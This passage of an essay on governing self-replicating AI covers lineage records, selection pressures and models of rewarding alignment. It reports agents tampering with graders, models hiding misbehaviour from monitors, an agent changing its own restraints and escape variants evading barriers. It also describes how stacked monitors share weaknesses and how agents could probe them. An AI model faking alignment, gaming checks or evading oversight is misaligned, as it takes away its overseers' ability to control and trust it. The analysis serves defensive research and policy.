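None of these measures can recall weights that are already public. Signatures and revocation work only on computers that check them, and anyone who has downloaded a model can remove the check. New rules would mainly limit access to later, more capable models. They would also hinder research, since much of the evidence about self-copying and hidden traits comes from experiments on open-weight models.

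Lineage records should take little storage. If each of the 50,000 daily changes in the earlier example needed a five-kilobyte entry, the records would grow by 250 megabytes a day. Saving a full copy of a 14-billion-weight model for each change would take about 1,400 terabytes a day, so developers would have to store only the changes and a checksum.

Acting on the records would take more work. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants on Hugging Face, and if researchers found an inherited fault in it, someone would have to test each one. Voluntary records also get worse over time, as the shrinking model descriptions on Hugging Face show. Keeping records accurate would probably require a law, or a platform that refused uploads without them.

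Centralised control is also risky, because whoever decides which AI systems may reproduce has power over everyone who relies on them. A government could approve only models that serve its interests. If most systems descended from a few approved models, they would also share many weaknesses. But adding independent sites increases the chance that at least one lets a system escape. If each site has a 1% chance of this per year, the annual chance of at least one escape is about 10% with ten sites and about 63% with 100.

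Control can be strict without a single owner. Several companies could copy their own models under common rules, while outside inspectors checked their records and had the power to stop them. This extends Gong and colleagues' principle that whoever proposes a change should not also approve it. This arrangement is less centralised than Müller and colleagues want, but it would be harder for one company or government to abuse.

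### How much precaution costs

Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because AI development is secretive and may accelerate itself. They say they share Hendrycks's intuition that regulators need to act immediately.

Boudry doubts that technical experts have the right knowledge for this judgement, since it depends partly on what it means for a system to have goals. He also argues that precaution can itself do harm. His examples include opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine.

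Müller and colleagues' rule is stronger than the Rio Declaration they cite because it considers only the worst outcome. The declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", which leaves room for Boudry's objection. Boudry accepts that risks of irreversible catastrophe may need special treatment, and notes that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle".

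A simple calculation shows why they can agree on some measures but not others. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a one-year ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and the ban would halve the risk for that year. The ban is worthwhile if the risk without it is above 0.02%. If a ban on publishing model weights did 100 times as much harm as the first ban and reduced the risk equally, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2%. Few people have a legitimate need to release self-replicating agents, so Boudry can support the first ban without accepting the precautionary principle. The case for measures that do more harm depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which neither side estimates in their exchange.

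## Changing which traits are favoured

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's third recommendation is to "reshape selection pressures so that deception and loss of control are disfavored", according to the abstract in The Living Library. This could help even if people fail to limit how many AI systems reproduce, because it changes which ones leave the most descendants. Boudry accepts the reasoning, writing in Quillette that evolution by itself would not make AI selfish or dangerous because "everything depends on the selection pressures".

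### Who selects AI systems

Rana and Singh list rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as possible selection pressures. Different groups apply them, so no single reform would change them all.

| Who selects | What they tend to reward | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | High scores in training and on benchmarks | Rejecting versions that deceive in hidden tests |
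| Buyers | Low prices, useful work and agreeable answers | Published audits, and liability for harm |
| Platforms | Downloads and the time users spend | Ranking models partly by safety |
| Regulators | Passing the required tests | Unannounced tests that change each time |
| Attackers | Getting past filters | Quick repairs that make each success short-lived |

A variant usually goes through several of these stages, and their effects multiply. If users' liking for flattery gives a flattering model 10% more descendants and developers' tests reduce that number by 5%, the combined effect is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so flattery still spreads. It declines only if someone else adds a further penalty. For example, a platform that cut the model's descendants by another 10% would bring the figure to 0.94.

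Müller and colleagues want developers to use routine testing to put deceptive systems at a disadvantage, according to The Brighter Side of News. Imperfect tests could be enough. If a deceptive variant leaves 30% more descendants when undetected and none when detected, the formula used earlier for law-breaking agents gives a threshold of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Deception declines if testers detect it more often than that.

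This calculation assumes that all deception is equally easy to notice. If testers always catch crude lies but never catch subtle ones, subtle deception keeps its full 30% advantage. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to look slow under similar conditions, so the tests would have to resemble ordinary use closely enough that a variant could not tell the two apart.

### Objective tests instead of human judges

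Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests of performance on a well-defined computational task, so that people don't judge the programs or their successors themselves. For example, a program could get successors by producing mathematical proofs that a proof checker accepts, and appealing to people would not help it get more.

Removing the selection for deceiving evaluators would be valuable, because the ability to mislead people helps with almost any goal, including escape. But programs could still exploit faults in the test, a skill that also helps with escape. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

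Harris also recommends an upper limit on fitness, because without one, useless or harmful programs can keep reappearing in large numbers. Capping the computing power that each program's successors receive could also weaken selection for deception. In the earlier example, capability contributed up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. With a cap of 10, a fully capable program gains nothing from deception. However, a program with 7 units of capability and 3 of deception also reaches the cap, so the cap does not favour a fully capable, honest program over it.

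The main drawback of selecting AI systems only on checkable work is that much of what people value has no objective test. No program can check whether a story is moving or whether advice to a grieving person was kind. Under this rule, AI systems would improve at mathematics and programming while their other abilities stagnated or declined. Companies would also resist the rule, since their customers pay for those other abilities.

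Developers could sometimes judge programs by later results instead of opinions. For a tutoring program, they could use pupils' exam results instead of the pupils' ratings, though each generation would then take months. Another compromise is to give human judgement less weight. If it counted a tenth as much in Harris's model, the greatest advantage of deception would fall from 30% to 3%, and a deceptive program would take about 311 generations instead of 35 to go from 1% to 99% of the population. That is six years instead of eight months for models with a new generation every week, but only about seven weeks for agents with a new generation every four hours.

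### Rewarding systems that help people

People can also reward useful behaviour directly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an AI population in which each instance is a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of a model. An instance can use everything it earns to make new copies, or it can help people, which reduces the number of new copies by a fraction c. Lo and Zhao call the first choice self-directed and the second aligned.

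People may respond by giving an instance extra copies, equal to a fraction B of the normal number. They try to reward only the aligned instances but make mistakes. The accuracy s is the probability that they reward an aligned instance, and they reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Relative to the normal number of copies, the averages are

aligned: 1 − c + sB

self-directed: 1 + (1 − s)B

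Subtracting the second from the first gives (2s − 1)B − c. If r = 2s − 1, alignment is favoured in normal times when

rB > c

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. If c is 0.5 and B is 1, an accuracy of 0.8 makes r equal to 0.6. Aligned instances then leave 1.3 times the normal number of copies and self-directed ones 1.2 times, so alignment spreads. At an accuracy of 0.7, r is 0.4, and aligned instances leave 1.2 times the normal number while self-directed ones leave 1.3 times, because too much of the same reward goes to self-directed instances.

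Alignment can also survive when rB is less than c, because it works as insurance. Instances of one lineage share weights and often data centres, so a single fault can stop them all. If people restore only aligned instances, a lineage that never helps anyone disappears at the first such failure. A lineage that always helps is safe but grows more slowly the rest of the time. The best long-run strategy is often a mixture. When people give no rewards except restoration, the share of aligned actions that selection favours is

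f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)H/r

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and H is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what Lo and Zhao call leakage, the restoration that self-directed instances receive by mistake. The third is self-repair, which makes people's help less valuable. If the result is below zero, selection favours zero alignment. The table uses p = 0.05 and c = 0.1.

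| Accuracy, s | Self-repair, H | Favoured share of aligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0% |

An AI system's dependence on people therefore makes it helpful only if people can tell which systems help them. That dependence may not last. Lo and Zhao show that once putting resources into self-repair protects a lineage better than putting the same resources into helping people, selection switches abruptly to favouring self-repair. Alignment can also disappear without new technology if a growing number of instances has to share a fixed amount of human help.

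People may also stop checking AI systems. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the alignment it produces, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao model willingness to check as an inherited trait, which would change only over many human generations. But the same problem can arise much faster between companies, because a company that pays for careful checks bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit. Public funding for these checks would be one remedy.

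Even if selection favours some alignment, that may not be enough for people to thrive in the long run. In one set of simulations, at least 32% of AI actions had to be aligned for that to happen. People reached that level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures struck. Nobody knows the real values of p, c or s, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The most useful result for policy is that the accuracy of a reward can matter more than its size.

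### When penalties are too strong

Accuracy matters for punishment too. In another version of the model, people take away a fraction of the offspring of every instance they judge to be self-directed, and 10% of their judgments are wrong. Being aligned reduces the number of copies an instance leaves by 10%. An instance can instead look aligned, which always works but reduces its copies by 15%, or reproduce outside people's control, which reduces them by 20%. The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, relative to an instance that has none of these reductions and is not punished.

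| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Only looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Genuine alignment does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a heavier penalty, aligned instances punished by mistake lose so much that faking becomes the better strategy. If people were wrong only 5% of the time, genuine alignment would still do better with a 100% penalty, by 0.855 to 0.85. The assumption that nobody ever exposes a fake is pessimistic, because heavy penalties would also hurt fakers if some were exposed.

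Lo and Zhao cite some evidence for the effect. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The experiment shows what a penalty can teach a single model during training, but it did not test how selection changes a population.

Alignment bred into AI systems can also disappear after control ends, much as feral animals can lose traits that helped only their owners. If fully aligned systems make 5% fewer copies per generation than self-directed rivals and get no reward for alignment, their numbers relative to those rivals fall to about 8% (0.95^50) of the starting level after 50 generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. People would therefore have to keep rewarding alignment for as long as AI systems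 reproduce.

### What resistance management can teach

Doctors and farmers have long tried to slow the evolution of resistance, and some of their methods would work better on software than others.

Combining barriers is a strategy from biology that transfers well to AI if the barriers don't share a weakness. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once, and engineers build several safeguards into microbes, because a variant that escapes one is unlikely to escape them all. If each of two independent barriers lets through one AI variant in 10,000, only one in 100 million gets past both. But if one variant in 100,000 can steal a password that switches off both barriers, about one in 100,000 gets past, which is a thousand times as many. Two monitors built on the same language model probably share a weakness of this kind, because the same wording may fool both.

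The barriers also have to work at the same time. If defenders add the second only after the first has failed, the variants that got past the first may already have 10,000 copies, and there is then a 63% chance that at least one gets past the second. An agent that searches deliberately can also solve the barriers one at a time if it can tell which one stopped it. This takes about 20,000 random attempts on average, instead of 100 million. Defenders can make this harder by responding the same way whichever barrier stops the agent.

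Rotation is less promising. Doctors and farmers sometimes alternate between treatments in the hope that resistance to one will fade while they use another. Resistance fades quickly only if it hinders reproduction, as it did for some of the bacteria in the Seville patient. An AI agent can store a method for evading an old filter with almost no effect on its reproduction, and exact copying preserves the method. If the method slowed reproduction by 0.1%, selection would need about 9,200 generations, or more than four years at four hours per generation, to reduce it from 99% of the population to 1%.

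Refuges, which slow the evolution of insecticide resistance on farms, do not work for copied software. Farmers who grow maize or cotton that makes its own insecticide often plant some of the ordinary crop nearby as a refuge. Susceptible insects survive there and mate with the few resistant ones from the insecticidal crop. Most of the offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene, which is usually too little to protect them. This depends on sexual reproduction, whereas a copied program inherits its parent's entire escape method even when the programs around it are susceptible.

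Some cancer doctors have tried a related approach that does not depend on mating. They give just enough of a drug to keep a tumour small, so that cells still sensitive to the drug survive to compete with the resistant ones. Applied to feral AI, this would mean deliberately leaving some copies running, each of which could produce new escape variants. It might make sense, but only if eradication had already failed.

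Acting early is the lesson from biology that applies best to AI. Under the earlier formula for evolutionary rescue, a control that removes half the copies in each generation has a 0.4% chance of letting an escape variant through if it starts when there are 100 copies. If the copies double every week and defenders wait ten weeks, the population reaches 102,400 and the chance rises to 98%. The true risk would be higher, because the population would have produced some escape variants while it was growing. But to act when there are only 100 copies, someone has to notice them among billions of computers.

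### Policing

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. Workers lay roughly 7% of a typical colony's male eggs, yet only about 0.1% of its adult males are workers' sons. Workers benefit from this policing because the queen mates with many males, which makes most workers half-sisters. On average, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (¼) than to a half-sister's sons (⅛).

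*Evolutionary Connectionism* states the general principle that preventing the parts of a larger whole from replicating independently reduces the differences in fitness between them. A worker insect whose eggs nearly always get eaten gains little by laying them, so a tendency to lay more eggs does not spread.

AI agents could police each other in a similar way, but Hamilton's rule implies that selection could favour inspectors that protect exact copies of themselves. Inspectors should therefore come from a different lineage from the agents they inspect, and people should keep or replace them according to how well they find violations.

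Rewarding inspectors for every report would favour false accusations. Operators could avoid this by planting known violations among normal behaviour, then rewarding inspectors for finding them and penalising them for accusing innocent agents. The objective test that Harris recommends is unusually easy to build here because the operators already know the right answers.

Planted copies could also help people estimate how many escaped AI systems they have missed. Suppose defenders hide 100 harmless copies on computers whose owners have agreed, and an AI inspector finds 60 of them along with 12 systems that really escaped. If both kinds are equally hard to find, about 20 systems escaped (12/0.6), and about eight have not been found. The true number is probably higher, since the escaped systems that survive longest tend to be the best hidden.

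The inspectors should not spread on their own. In August 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia that broke into computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and fix the vulnerability Blaster had used. Welchia generated so much traffic that it also disrupted networks. Building an AI inspector that could enter any computer and copy itself there would be a worse mistake.

### Restraints that cancer removes

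The body also restrains its own cells. The TP53 gene makes a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to kill itself. Elephants have about 20 copies of this gene, which may help explain why they seldom die of cancer despite having far more cells than people. But about half of human cancers have a mutation in TP53. A cell that loses this restraint can multiply faster, so selection inside the body favours it.

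Restraints built into an AI agent have the same weakness if the agent or its descendants can change them, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. An outside inspector is safer because changing the agent's code does not change the inspector, although an agent might still deceive or attack it.

Most human cells can also divide only about 50 times, because the ends of their chromosomes get shorter at each division. Developers could limit how many times an AI system and its descendants may copy themselves. The limit would have to be much lower than 50, since 50 doublings would turn one copy into about a quadrillion, while five would produce 32. Most cancers evade the limit on cell division by rebuilding the ends of their chromosomes, and an agent that stored its own counter could reset it, so a server outside the agent should keep the count.

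### How many lineages to keep

In 1970, a fungal disease destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop. Most US maize had inherited a vulnerability to the disease because seed companies had used the same breeding stock. AI developers who build on only a few parent models take a similar risk. With so few parents, random drift can spread a harmful trait to every descendant even if selection acts weakly against it.

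Keeping more independent lineages reduces the chance that they all have the same flaw, but it also supplies more variation for selection to act on. If each lineage has a 5% chance of a certain flaw, the chance that ten independent lineages all have it is about one in ten trillion, while the chance that at least one has it is about 40%. This variety helps a hospital that needs only one working system, but it makes containment harder if the flaw lets a system escape, because a single escape may be enough for containment to fail.

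Developers could reduce this conflict by keeping several separately trained models but allowing little variation within each. They would copy each model exactly and change it only through reviewed releases. Hospitals and other users could then switch models if one failed, and inspectors would have only a few known versions to study.

Developers could also use drift deliberately, by choosing parents at random from all the models that are safe and capable enough instead of always taking the best scorers. With the figures used earlier for correlated traits, choosing from the top half instead of the top 10% reduces the rise in misleading skill from 0.43 to 0.19 standard deviations per generation. But the gain in capability falls by about the same proportion, from 1.42 to 0.65, so random choice slows evolution without changing its direction. The extra time helps only if developers use it to look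 for misleading models. A company that kept choosing the best scorers would improve its models faster than its competitors, so the practice would probably need an agreement between developers or a regulator to enforce it.
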